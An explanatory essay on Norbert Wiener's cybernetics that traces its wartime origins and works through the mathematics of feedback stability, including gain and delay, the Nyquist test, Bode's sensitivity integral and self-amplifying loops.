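# Wiener's cybernetics and the stability of learning machines

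## Who Wiener was and what a feedback loop is

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) coined the name in the summer of 1947 and published the field's founding book, *Cybernetics*, in 1948. Its central idea is feedback, in which information about what a system has done returns to the system and affects what it does next. Feedback can hold a system steady, make it swing back and forth, or push it further and further from where it began, depending on how strong the resulting correction is and how late it comes. Wiener also wrote about learning machines, by which he meant machines that revise their own rule of action based on past results. A neural network in training is such a machine, and the same questions about stability apply to it.

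### The anti-aircraft predictor

Wiener was a child prodigy who earned his doctorate at Harvard at nineteen and taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919. In September 1940, with Britain under air attack, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, hoping for "some corner of activity in which I may be of use". *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) opens with that letter. Wiener was soon working with the engineer Julian Bigelow on how to aim anti-aircraft guns.

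By 1940 aircraft flew at an appreciable fraction of a shell's speed, so a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. The simplest forecast extends the plane's present course in a straight line. This is a reasonable guess, because a pilot who weaves makes slower progress and spends longer in danger. Once the first shell bursts, though, he will probably start to dodge. The gunners would have little chance if he could dodge unpredictably, but too sharp a turn will knock him unconscious or break up the plane, the control surfaces take time to act, and under fire he tends to fall back on his training. His past track therefore helps predict his future one. Wiener and Bigelow looked for the mathematical operation on the past track that would minimize the forecast's average squared error.

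They found that the better a predictor followed smooth curves, the more easily small irregularities made it oscillate and the longer the oscillations lasted. The best design depended on the statistics of the flight paths.

The predictor had little success as a weapon. Wiener reported that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved paths, though he said the government used the principles for smoothing data. The historian Andrew Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project was not a success.

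The lasting idea from this work concerned the people involved. A human gun-pointer was part of the aiming system and a human pilot was part of the target, so the designers needed to describe human action in the same terms as the machinery. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that voluntary movement depends on feedback. When someone picks up a pencil, the movement keeps reducing the amount by which the pencil is *not yet picked up*. The person does not command particular muscles, and mostly could not name them. If this is right, a fault in the feedback loop should produce a recognisable disorder. Wiener and Bigelow asked the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot when reaching for something and go into uncontrollable oscillation. He answered at once that this was a well-known condition. It is called purpose tremor, and it often accompanies injury to the cerebellum,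 at the back of the brain.

Wiener counted this as a significant confirmation. The resemblance between a shaking hand and a badly adjusted machine is suggestive, but it does not establish that the mechanism is the same. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) were more careful in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, where they only "venture to suggest" that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. They also proposed a way to speak of purpose without mystery, by calling behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to some final condition. A torpedo that homes on its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement, though orderly, has no final condition to reach. They conceded that the definition was vague.

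The word "cybernetics" comes from the Greek for steersman. Wiener chose it partly because the steering engines of ships were among the earliest well-developed feedback machines, and partly in honour of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, whose 1868 paper on engine governors he regarded as the first significant one on feedback. ("Governor" descends from the same Greek word by way of Latin.)

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his account of cybernetics for general readers, Wiener (1950) links control to communication by explaining that anyone who gives an order sends a message, and that the order is effective control only if some message comes back to show whether the other party has understood and obeyed. Whether the other party is a person or a machine matters little to this pattern, as does the energy involved or whether the message travels by wire, lever or nerve. *A Recapitulation of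 the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early cybernetics paper, describes information as what travels around a closed path of this kind.

After the war Wiener publicly refused further military work and wrote a good deal about the social effects of automation. In that writing he warned that a machine may pursue a purpose its owners did not intend. In the preface to the enlarged 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, he wrote that ideas that had seemed novel and even shocking in 1948 were now so familiar to engineers that the book risked looking trite. The new chapters covered learning and self-reproducing machines, and brain waves as an example of a self-organising system.

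### One loop, taken apart

A house thermostat is set to 20 °C in a room that is at 17 °C. The setting of 20 is the *reference*, the value that the temperature reading should match. The *sensor* is a thermometer, which reads 17. The 3-degree difference is the *error*. The *controller* compares the reading with the reference and determines the correction. Here it is a switch that turns the heating on whenever the reading is below the reference. The furnace is the *effector*, the part that acts. The room, including its draughty windows and its occupants, is the *controlled system*. As the furnace warms the room, the reading rises and the error shrinks, until at 20 the switch turns the furnace off. The room then cools and the process starts again.

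The thermostat doesn't need information about why the room is cold, because an open window and a cold night call for the same correction. But it works only from the thermometer's reading. If someone hangs the thermometer above a hot lamp, the loop will keep the thermometer at 20 and leave the room chilly, and nothing in the loop will detect the problem.

Wiener set two other loops beside the thermostat, and the same parts turn up in each.

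| Part | House thermostat | Watt's governor | Railway signal tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Temperature on the dial | Speed implied by the weight of the balls and the setting of the linkage | Position the signalman has ordered |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Pair of spinning balls | Telltale |
| Controller | Switch | Rods and collar | Signalman |
| Effector | Furnace | Steam intake valve | Levers and their connections |
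| Controlled system | Room | Engine | Track switches and signal arms |

James Watt's governor regulates the speed of a steam engine. Maxwell, in *On Governors*, defined such a device as the part of a machine that keeps its velocity "nearly uniform". Two balls hang from rods on either side of a shaft that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and rise, and a collar linked to them closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls fall and the valve opens. The weights and the lengths of the rods set the reference, or target speed, so an engineer who wants a different speed has to alter the hardware. The correction is graded, whereas a simple thermostat only switches on or off. A heavier load needs a wider valve opening, which the governor can maintain only if the balls stay lower and the engine turns slightly slower than before. The governor therefore reduces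 the effect of the load but does not entirely remove it.

The controller in the signal tower is a man who pulls levers to set distant track switches and signals. He cannot safely assume that they have moved, because a switch may have frozen in place or snow may have bent a signal arm. Each switch and signal therefore has an indicator in the tower, called a telltale, that shows its actual state, and the signalman acts on that. Wiener compared it to the naval rule that a subordinate repeats an order back to show that he has heard and understood it. The telltale has to be connected to the switch itself, because one connected to the lever would show the signalman only his own order.

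The labels depend a little on where one draws the boundary of the controlled system. Wiener called the switches and signals the signalman's effectors, as if they were extensions of his hands, which makes sense if the aim is to regulate the movement of trains. In the table, the switches and signals are the controlled system because the telltale reports their position.

### How loops behave

Feedback is *negative* when it opposes the departure from the reference. In a toilet cistern, for example, the float rises with the water and closes the inlet. *Self-amplifying* feedback reinforces a change already under way. In a crowded restaurant, people raise their voices to be heard over the noise, which adds to the noise, so they raise them again. Engineers call this positive feedback, but the term does not imply approval. Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished the two kinds by sign. In positive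 feedback, the returned part of the output has the same sign as the original input, so it adds to the input without correcting it.

*Loop gain* is the factor by which a signal is multiplied in one trip round the loop. Suppose someone taps a microphone that stands in front of its own loudspeaker. If each trip returns the sound at half strength, the tap comes back as 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and is soon inaudible. If the volume is turned up so that each trip multiplies the sound by 1.1, the tap grows into a howl, until the amplifier reaches its limit. In a correcting loop the signal returns with its sign reversed, so a high gain makes the correction strong and possibly excessive.

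*Delay* is the time between a change in the controlled system and the correction for that change. For example, a bather using a shower at the end of a long pipe finds the water cold and turns the tap. Nothing happens, so he turns it further, and the hot water from both turns arrives together.

A system is *stable* if small disturbances die away instead of growing. A hanging lamp swings for a while after a knock and then comes to rest, while a broom balanced on its end falls over at a touch. A stable system can still give a bad result, since the thermostat with the lamp under its thermometer may be stable at the wrong temperature. Negative feedback does not guarantee stability either. Wiener noted that a badly designed thermostat can send a house into violent swings of temperature. Gain and delay cause these swings, and some simple mathematics explains how.

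### Acting on a fixed plan

A machine without feedback follows a pattern set in advance. Wiener's example in *The Human Use of Human Beings* is the figures that dance on top of a music box. Messages pass from the clockwork to the figures but not back, and the figures' past movements have practically no influence on their next ones. The clockwork would keep turning the same way even if a figure had snapped off.

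If a lift opened its outer doors when the car was due to arrive, it would work on most days, but when something delayed the car, a passenger could step into the empty shaft and die. Engineers therefore design the doors to open only when the car is there. Wiener defined feedback as controlling a machine by its actual performance rather than its expected performance.

Feedback also means the designer doesn't have to foresee every condition. A heavy gun swings easily when its grease is warm and sluggishly when the grease is frozen or full of sand. Without feedback, the designer would have to specify the right push for every temperature and amount of dirt. A feedback element measures how far the gun lags behind its ordered position and adds a push to match, whatever the cause of the lag. For the same reason, a driver who corrects each swerve as it happens can handle a light car and a heavy truck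 without learning a separate routine for each. If the added push is too strong, however, the gun swings past its mark and has to come back, perhaps in wider and wider swings.

Fixed plans can also be useful. Rosenblueth and colleagues give the example of a snake striking at a frog. The strike is probably over before a signal could travel from the snake's eye to its muscles in time to change it, so the snake uses information about the frog only before it strikes. Rosenblueth and colleagues considered continuous feedback more effective, particularly when the target moves. Feedback can also be combined with prediction. A duck hunter corrects the gap between where his gun is aimed and where the duck is going to be, and an anti-aircraft gun has to do the same.

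### Homeostasis

Many feedback loops in the body work without conscious control. In *homeostasis*, negative feedback keeps a vital quantity within narrow limits. The physiologist Walter Cannon, with whom Rosenblueth had worked, developed the concept. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, gives the example of body temperature, which sweating lowers and shivering raises. Wiener wrote that a change of half a degree centigrade in body temperature is generally a sign of illness and that a permanent change of five degrees is scarcely consistent with life.

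His list also includes the osmotic pressure and acidity of the blood, the removal of waste before it becomes toxic, the level of white cells and other defences against infection, heart rate and blood pressure, the reproductive cycle, and the handling of calcium, which must keep the bones hard without hardening the soft tissues. He thought these controls amounted to enough thermostats and governors for a large chemical plant.

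These loops run more slowly than those that guide a hand. They act mostly through glands and smooth muscle, and many of their messages travel as hormones or dissolved carbon dioxide, or along slower nerve fibres. The body can tolerate this slowness because very few internal changes do lasting damage within a fraction of a second.

### Cybernetics divides, and artificial intelligence takes another name

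For some years cybernetics held together as a movement. From 1946 the Macy conferences in the United States brought mathematicians and engineers together with physiologists, anthropologists and psychologists, and from 1949 the Ratio Club did something similar in Britain. But parts of the subject also developed separately. Engineers already had a theory of servomechanisms, machines that correct their own position, and control theory continued as a branch of engineering. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories defined information mathematically in 1948, and communication engineers built on his definition. According to Asaro, cybernetics slowly dissolved as a coherent field during the 1970s, and its ideas passed into fields including robotics, cognitive science, operations research, the study of dynamical systems and artificial neural networks.

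Artificial intelligence (AI) had separated from cybernetics well before then. John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, coined the term in a 1955 proposal for a summer meeting the following year, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1989) later wrote that one of his reasons was to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback, meaning feedback through continuously varying quantities such as voltages, was misguided, and he did not want to have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. The Dartmouth group concentrated on programming digital computers instead of building special machines. Alan Turing had argued for this approach in 1950, but McCarthy found little sign that the early AI researchers had read him.

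This is one participant's partisan memory, and the break was less complete than it suggests. McCarthy's colleague Marvin Minsky told McCarthy that Wiener had not influenced his own thinking, but he did acknowledge Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, whose 1943 paper on networks of idealised nerve cells historians count among the founding documents of cybernetics. Still, the two approaches did differ, as McCarthy's programme relied on logic and Wiener's on statistics, pattern recognition and control. In a passage reproduced in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan points out that Wiener's agenda now dominates the field under the name that McCarthy gave it.

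## Why a correcting loop can start to oscillate

The fourth chapter of *Cybernetics* opens with two patients in a neurological clinic. One can move his legs on request, but he walks with his eyes on the ground and kicks each leg forward. If a doctor blindfolds him, he totters and falls. The other seems healthy at rest. When someone offers him a cigarette, his hand swings past it, then back past it, and keeps swinging violently from side to side without picking it up. If someone hands him a glass of water, he spills all of it before he can drink.

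Neither man is weak. The man who kicks has tabes dorsalis, in which late-stage syphilis damages the part of the spinal cord that receives sensations. He can no longer feel the position of his legs through his joints, tendons and soles, so he relies on his eyes and the balance organs of his inner ear. The man who misses the cigarette has the purpose tremor that Rosenblueth described to Wiener and Bigelow, and he can still feel where his hand is. Wiener thought it likely that the cerebellum controls how strongly the muscles respond to that feeling, and that an injury there makes the response disproportionate.

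Tabes is therefore a fault in the sensor, and purpose tremor is a fault in the controller. Watching his legs helps the patient with tabes because his eyes partly replace the missing sensor. The patient with the tremor already has the information he needs but corrects by the wrong amount. Even when every correction is aimed at the target, the hand can end up further from it each time, as some arithmetic shows.

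### Gain and delay in numbers

Suppose a caretaker visits a boiler room once an hour, reads how far the building is below the temperature he wants, and changes the temperature by g times that error. If e(n) is the error at hour n, then

e(n+1) = e(n) − g·e(n) = (1 − g)e(n).

Every visit multiplies the error by 1 − g. The error dies away if that number is between −1 and 1, so g must be between 0 and 2. At g = 1 the caretaker removes the whole error at once. Between 1 and 2 he overshoots, but by less each time. At exactly 2, a building that starts 10 degrees too cold is 10 degrees too warm an hour later, then 10 too cold again, and it keeps swinging by the same amount forever. Above 2 the swings grow, even though every correction is still in the right direction.

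Now suppose his reading is an hour old. He goes on heating for an hour after the building has reached the right temperature, and the rule becomes

e(n+1) = e(n) − g·e(n−1).

The table starts each case with an error of 10, which had also been 10 an hour earlier.

| Gain g | Error with a fresh reading | Error with a reading one hour old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … | 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25, 0 … |
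| 1 | 10, 0, 0 … | 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 … |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 … | 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36.25 … |
| 2.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 … | 10, −15, −40, −2.5, 97.5 … |

A gain of 1.5 was safe with a fresh reading, but with an hour-old one it makes the error grow. Substituting e(n) = rⁿ into the equation for the error gives r² − r + g = 0, whose roots multiply to g. When g is above 1/4, the roots are a complex pair, each of size √g, so the error oscillates and its swings change in size by a factor of √g each hour. The swings shrink if g is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, so one hour of delay halves the limit from 2 to 1. With a delay of d hours, the limit is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is about 0.62 for two hours and 0.45 for three.

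Many controllers act continuously instead of in steps. If x is the error, k the rate of correction and T the delay, the equation is

x′(t) = −k·x(t − T).

The error dies away for any positive k if there is no delay, but with a delay T it dies away only while kT is below π/2, or about 1.57. At the borderline, the error oscillates as a sine wave with constant amplitude. The rate of change of a sine wave runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of the wave, and the minus sign shifts the wave by half a cycle, so the two sides of the equation match only if the delay is a quarter of a cycle. The full cycle then lasts 4T, and for the amplitudes to match, k must equal π/(2T).

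Suppose hot water takes T = 5 seconds to travel through the long shower pipe to the bather. If he turns the tap at a rate k times how cold he feels, k must stay below about 0.31 per second for the temperature to settle. At that limit, the water swings between too hot and too cold with a period of 20 seconds. Only the product kT matters, so a pipe half as long would let him correct twice as fast. To avoid any overshoot, he must keep kT at or below 1/e, or about 0.37.

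### Wiener's formula and the Nyquist test

A real motor or furnace follows slow changes well and fast ones badly, rather than responding in full after a fixed delay. To model this, Wiener treated machines as *linear*, meaning that the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. He also assumed that a machine's response to a given input doesn't change over time. Such a machine turns a steady sine wave into another of the same frequency, changing only its size and timing.

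One complex number, A, can therefore describe what the machine does at each frequency. We can picture A as an arrow drawn from the centre of a sheet of paper. The arrow's length is the size of the output divided by the size of the input, and its angle is the change in timing. An arrow pointing right means no delay, and one pointing left means the output is half a cycle late and so upside down.

In Wiener's loop, an order X comes in and a subtractor takes the returned signal away from it. What remains, Y, drives the motor, whose output is AY. A multiplier scales this output by a number λ and sends λAY back to the subtractor. So

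Y = X − λAY, which gives Y = X/(1 + λA),

and the output of the whole loop is

AY = X · A/(1 + λA).

Feedback replaces the operator A with A/(1 + λA), where λA is the loop gain. The loop can start to oscillate if the denominator is zero at some frequency, which happens when A = −1/λ. A signal at that frequency returns from its trip around the loop at its original size but half a cycle late. The subtractor then inverts it, which puts it back in step with the original signal. The loop therefore reinforces changes at this frequency instead of opposing them, and the oscillation can continue without any input.

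According to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*, it became increasingly clear during the nineteenth century that feedback systems were prone to instability, and Routh in England and Hurwitz in Switzerland independently found a criterion for it. Their criterion uses the coefficients of the system's equation. In 1932, Harry Nyquist of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a different test that needs only the response at each frequency, which an engineer can measure. *Regeneration Theory and Experiment* (1934), a follow-up from the same laboratories, praised the test for its simple form and for not depending on a particular circuit.

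Wiener's version of the test uses a diagram. The tip of the arrow A traces a curve as the frequency rises from the lowest to the highest. Adding the curve's mirror image across the horizontal axis, which represents the negative frequencies, gives a closed curve. If the point −1/λ, on the left half of that axis, lies outside the closed curve, the loop is stable. If it lies inside, the loop goes into a growing oscillation, and if it lies on the curve, the oscillation will usually neither grow nor shrink. Because a curve may cross itself, Wiener defined the inside as everything that one can reach by stepping off to the right while following the curve in the direction of rising frequency. Weak feedback puts the point far to the left. Raising λ moves it towards the centre, and in simple cases the loop reaches the limit of stability when the point first meets the curve.

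Wiener applied this test to some standard machines. The simplest is a *lag*, which behaves like a thermometer dipped in hot water. The gap between its reading and the water's temperature closes quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The lag's operator is 1/(1 + kz), where k is the time the lag takes to close about 63 per cent of the gap. The symbol z stands for taking the rate of change, and for a steady oscillation at frequency y it equals iy, where i is the square root of −1.

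| Machine | Operator A | Shape of the curve | Leftmost crossing of the negative axis | Limit on λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lag | 1/(1 + kz) | Circle to the right of centre | None | None |
| Two equal lags | 1/(1 + kz)² | Heart shape | None | None |
| Three equal lags | 1/(1 + kz)³ | Larger loop that curls round the centre | −1/8 | 8 |
| Pure delay of T | e^(−Tz) | Circle of radius 1 round the centre | −1 | 1 |

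One lag never delays a wave by more than a quarter of a cycle. Two lags can delay it by almost half a cycle, but only at frequencies so high that almost nothing gets through. Three lags can delay it by more than half a cycle while some of the signal still gets through. The curve for three lags starts at 1 on the right, sweeps clockwise below the axis, crosses above the axis at −1/8, and reaches the centre from above. The test point is outside the curve at −0.25 when λ = 4, and inside it at −0.1 when λ = 10.

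The printed text of *Cybernetics* gives the limit for three lags as 1/8. This is a slip, since 1/8 is the distance at which the curve crosses the axis, and λ is one over that distance. The algebra confirms it. The denominator 1 + λA is zero when

(1 + kz)³ = −λ.

One cube root of −λ is a negative number. The other two have length λ^(1/3) and point 60 degrees above and below the positive axis, so each has real part ½λ^(1/3). Subtracting 1 gives kz a real part of ½λ^(1/3) − 1. The oscillation dies away if this is negative, which requires λ to be below 8. At λ = 8, each lag halves the wave's amplitude and delays it by a sixth of a cycle. Together the three lags reduce the amplitude to an eighth and delay the wave by half a cycle, and a feedback factor of 8 restores the amplitude exactly.

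The same calculation for n equal lags, with n at least 3, gives a limit of 1/cosⁿ(π/n). The limit is 4 for four lags and about 2.4 for six, and it approaches 1 as n grows. This fits the last row of the table, because a long chain of very short lags behaves much like a pure delay. The bather could go up to π/2 instead of 1 because a tap stays where he leaves it, so his corrections add up over time, whereas Wiener's delay only returns each signal late.

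With two lags, the loop is stable however large λ is, but a larger λ makes it swing more times before it settles. Solving (1 + kz)² = −λ gives kz = −1 ± i√λ, so increasing λ makes the swings faster without making them die away any sooner. At λ = 100, the output goes through about 1.6 cycles while the swings shrink to 37 per cent of their size. Any real machine also has some further small lag in a pipe, wire or bearing, and a third lag limits how large λ can be before the loop becomes unstable.

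Turning the gain down does not always help, either. Hendrik Bode, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described *conditionally stable* amplifiers in *Relations Between Attenuation and Phase in Feedback Amplifier Design*. Their curve encloses the test point at a lower gain but not at full gain. Such an amplifier may start to howl, or "sing" as engineers put it, when its vacuum tubes weaken with age. It may also sing when it is switched on, because the gain has to rise from zero through the unstable range. Designers therefore usually avoided conditional stability.

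### The ship that needs two feedbacks

A single feedback loop cannot control a system with three equal lags as tightly as a designer might like, but Wiener pointed out that two or three loops, one after another, can. His practical example, a ship that steers itself by gyrocompass, came from the engineer LeRoy MacColl, who wrote *Fundamental theory of servomechanisms* (1945).

The quartermaster sets a course, and the compass shows how far the ship has strayed from it. In the obvious design this deviation opens the valves of the steering engine, and the rudder turns at a speed proportional to the deviation. But the rudder's angle determines how hard the water pushes the ship round. That push determines the ship's angular acceleration, not its heading. The valve setting therefore controls the third derivative of the heading, and if θ is the deviation,

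θ‴ = −cθ

for some positive number c. A solution of the form e^(zt) needs z³ = −c. These are the same cube roots as before, without the −1 that kept the three lags stable at low gain. Two of them have a positive real part however small c is, so the ship weaves in wider and wider curves at any setting. When the ship comes back to its course the deviation is zero and the valves close, but the rudder stays where it was, hard over, and carries the ship through to the other side. Wiener also worked out the case with friction in the water, and a single feedback still fails.

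If the rudder's angle, rather than its speed, were proportional to the ship's deviation, the rudder would return to the centre as the ship did, and with friction the loop would be stable at any gain. The designer can achieve this by adding an inner loop, in which the difference between the ship's deviation and the rudder's current angle drives the valves. If the valves open wide enough, the rudder closely follows the deviation. Wiener wrote that automatic steering by gyrocompass usually worked this way.

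Wiener thought the body needed more than one feedback to control a movement. The position of a hand reaching for a cigarette depends on many joints, and a single feedback based on its distance from the cigarette could not stabilise so complicated a system. *Postural feedbacks* support this voluntary feedback by maintaining the general tone of the muscles. An injury to the cerebellum upsets the voluntary loop, which is why purpose tremor appears only when the patient tries to do something. The tremor of Parkinson's disease, by contrast, is most typical at rest and often eases during a task. Wiener mentioned surgeons with Parkinsonism who operated quite efficiently, and he counted the condition among the diseases of the postural feedbacks. The difference between the tremors is good evidence that they come from different faults, but it does not by itself show which loops are involved, and Wiener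 regarded tracing them as work still to do.

### What feedback buys, and Bode's integral

A designer accepts the risk of oscillation because feedback makes performance depend less on the load and on the condition of the machinery. Suppose an amplifier's amplification, A, is 1,000 and λ is 0.1. Feedback reduces the total amplification to 1,000/101, or about 9.90. If the amplifier deteriorates and A falls to 500, the total becomes 500/51, or about 9.80, a drop of about 1 per cent. In general, a small fractional change in A produces a fractional change in the output that is smaller by a factor of 1 + λA.

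This works only where 1 + λA has a size greater than 1. Elsewhere feedback magnifies the effect of a change. Wiener wrote that heavy negative feedback makes a system more stable at low frequencies but generally less stable at some high ones. On his diagram, feedback helps at every frequency only if the whole curve lies outside a circle of radius 1/λ around the point −1/λ. (The book prints "inside", but the formula above it requires "outside".) With two equal lags and λ = 8, for example, the loop cuts the effect of very slow disturbances to one ninth. It reduces disturbances only up to a frequency of about 2.2/k. Above that it magnifies them, by as much as 73 per cent at about 3.3/k.

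Telephone engineers had worked out this trade-off in some detail before *Cybernetics* appeared. Bode showed that in an amplifier circuit with no surplus delay, the rate at which the gain falls with frequency largely determines how late the wave comes out. If the gain halves with each doubling of frequency, the wave is a quarter of a cycle late, and if the gain falls to a quarter, the wave is half a cycle late, which is the dangerous amount. The designer therefore has to let the loop gain fall gently and keep control of the circuit until the gain is safely below 1.

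Bode estimated that, with normal safety margins, a designer must control an amplifier's behaviour beyond its useful band for one doubling of frequency per 10 decibels of feedback, plus roughly one more doubling. Thirty decibels, a factor of about 32, requires control over a band 16 times as wide as the useful one. Sixty decibels, a factor of 1,000, requires a band more than 100 times as wide. With 60 decibels of feedback, an amplifier with a useful band of 4 megacycles must be controlled to beyond 400 megacycles.

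There is also an exact law, which carries Bode's name. His textbook, *Network Analysis and Feedback Amplifier Design* (1945), grew out of a course he gave to his colleagues, and it came out three years before *Cybernetics*. Let S = 1/(1 + λA), the *sensitivity*, be the fraction of a disturbance that remains after feedback at each frequency ω. If the system is stable before anyone closes the loop, and the loop gain falls off faster at high frequencies than a single lag would make it, then

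∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = 0.

ln|S| is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces disturbances (|S| below 1) and positive where it magnifies them. On a graph of ln|S| against frequency, the area below the zero line must equal the area above it, whichever controller is used.

The condition about the falling gain is necessary. Frazzoli's *Lecture 16* (2011) gives a separate formula for loops whose gain falls off like that of a single lag, and for Wiener's one-lag machine it comes to −πλ/(2k). That loop reduces error at every frequency, but only as long as nothing else in it causes a lag.

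The engineer Gunter Stein emphasized this law in a 1989 lecture, later published as *Respect the Unstable* (2003). He treated the integral as a conservation law and proposed calling the conserved quantity "dirt". In this analogy, a control designer is a ditch digger who can move dirt from one frequency to another but never get rid of any. Others call this the waterbed effect, as in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019), because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it somewhere else.

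Stein argued that engineers cannot avoid the problem by spreading the dirt in a very thin layer over the unlimited range of high frequencies. Even a thin layer requires the loop gain to follow a precise pattern over a very wide band, and no physical system is that predictable. Above some frequency, which he called the available bandwidth, the metal flexes, the computer samples too slowly, or the air behaves in ways nobody has modelled. Nearly all of the dirt therefore has to fit below that frequency.

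The trade-off is worse if the controlled system is unstable on its own, like a broom balanced on its end. Engineers extended Bode's law to such systems and found that the integral equals π times the sum of the growth rates of the unstable motions. Overall, the loop then magnifies disturbances more than it reduces them, whatever the controller does. For a stick with its weight at the top, the growth rate is the square root of the ratio of gravitational acceleration to the stick's length, so shorter sticks fall faster.

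Stein estimated that a person's eyes, brain and limbs can work as a controller up to about 2 cycles per second. The unavoidable magnification, spread as evenly as possible over that range, is about 2.2 for a stick one metre long, 4.2 for 30 centimetres and 12 for 10 centimetres. At such levels a slight imperfection in the controller will destabilize the loop. Stein concluded that this is why people can balance a long stick but not a very short one.

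The same law limited the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speed for efficiency, which left it highly unstable at lower speeds. Flying it by hand would have been like balancing a stick one foot long. Its unstable motion grew at 6 per second, and the flexing of the airframe and the sampling rate of the computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Stein used these figures and the performance the designers wanted to calculate that no controller could keep the magnification below about 1.75, which was too high to meet the usual military safety margins. Several teams had searched for an acceptable design with advanced software and found none, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption from the specification. Stein suggested as a rule of thumb that the available bandwidth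 should be at least ten times the rate at which the instability grows.

### Oscillations that stop growing

A linear loop does not set the size of its oscillations. An oscillation in such a loop is a sine wave multiplied by a growing or shrinking exponential, so a loop past its stability limit would swing wider forever. Real swings usually stop growing at some size, because the parts of a machine stop responding in proportion when a signal is large.

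Wiener suggested an amplifier whose gain falls as the average size of its input rises. As a simple version, suppose the caretaker corrects by a factor of 2.5 when the error is tiny but by a smaller factor when it is large, so that g = 2.5/(1 + |e|/100). Starting from 10, the error goes to −12.7, 15.5, −18.0 and 20.2, and approaches a steady swing between 25 and −25, where g is exactly 2. Starting from 60, it goes to −33.8 and 29.3, and shrinks towards the same swing. The system's own properties now determine the size of the oscillation as well as its frequency.

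Wiener's physical example was an organ pipe. In theory, air could flow smoothly across the lip of the pipe without making a sound. But at certain speeds that flow is unstable, and the slightest disturbance starts a vibration that draws energy from the stream. As the vibration gets stronger, it at first draws more energy, but it also loses more. The gain and the loss follow different laws, and the note settles at the loudness where they are equal.

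An ordinary thermostat behaves similarly. Suppose the room warms by 0.2 °C a minute with the furnace on and cools by 0.1 °C a minute with it off, and the thermometer reading lags by five minutes. If the thermostat is set to 20 °C, the room will rise to 21 °C before the furnace stops, fall to 19.5 °C before it starts again, and repeat this cycle indefinitely. The furnace heats at the same rate whether the error is large or small.

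These cycles need not resemble the natural swing of any part of the system. Wiener cited the Dutch physicist Balthasar van der Pol and gave the example of gas leaking into a chamber where a pilot light is burning. The mixture explodes each time it reaches a critical concentration, and the interval between explosions depends only on how fast gas and air come in, how fast the burnt products escape, and what mixture will ignite. Wiener noted that a regular oscillation that is not a sine wave at least suggests that the system is not linear. He thought some bodily tremors might be oscillations that settle at a fixed size, but he had only sketched the theory and said the work remained to be done.

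Limits on a machine's strength do not always keep an oscillation from growing. If the controlled system is unstable by itself, only the controller keeps it stable, and it can no longer do so once it reaches its limit. Stein showed this in a simulation of the X-29 aircraft that limited how fast its control surfaces could move. After small commands, the aircraft overshot by about 100 per cent and then settled. With larger commands, the surfaces reached their maximum speed, and a very slight further increase in the commands made the aircraft diverge completely.

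A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter, which was about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in February 1989, and the pilot escaped with minor injuries. The official findings were not complete when Stein spoke, but press reports blamed how the control program behaved once the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could. The manufacturer had already redesigned the program. Stein thought a redesign could help by assuming a lower available bandwidth for large movements, but by Bode's law the aircraft would then respond less well to disturbances.

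## Feedback that amplifies itself

The caretaker's growing swings showed that negative feedback can be unstable. Less obviously, self-amplifying feedback settles if a small enough fraction of each change returns through the loop. The sign of the feedback alone therefore doesn't determine whether a loop is stable.

### Adding up the returns

Suppose a visitor spends £100 in a village where people spend half of their income in one another's shops. The shopkeepers who take the £100 spend £50 of it, the people who take the £50 spend £25, and so on. Each payment causes another, so the feedback is self-amplifying, but the total spending approaches a limit of £200.

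In general, suppose a fraction g of each change returns after a trip round the loop. After n trips, a change of size 1 has become

S = 1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ.

Multiplying S by g moves every term along one place. Subtracting gS from S therefore cancels everything except the first term of S and the last term of gS:

(1 − g)S = 1 − gⁿ⁺¹.

If g is below 1, gⁿ⁺¹ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 1/(1 − g). If g is exactly 1, every trip adds the same amount. If g is above 1, every trip adds more than the one before.

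| g | Total after 1 trip | After 5 | After 20 | After 50 | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.69 | 8.91 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 21 | 51 | None |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 7.72 | 64.0 | 1,281 | None |

(Putting g = 1.1 into 1/(1 − g) gives −10, but the formula doesn't apply there, because the total never settles.)

When g is just below 1, small increases in it have a large effect. Raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the final total to 20, and raising it to 0.99 makes the total 100. The loop also takes longer to settle, reaching nine tenths of its final total after 3 trips at g = 0.5, 21 trips at 0.9 and 229 trips at 0.99. The same sum applies to any loop in which a fixed share of each change returns. The share may change in loops such as AI systems that help to build AI systems, or models trained on their own output.

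If the signal returns with its sign reversed, the total is 1 − g + g² − …, which approaches 1/(1 + g). This sum also settles only if g is below 1.

| | g = 0.5 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Return adds to the change | 1, 1.5, 1.75 … settles at 2 | 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.64 … runs away |
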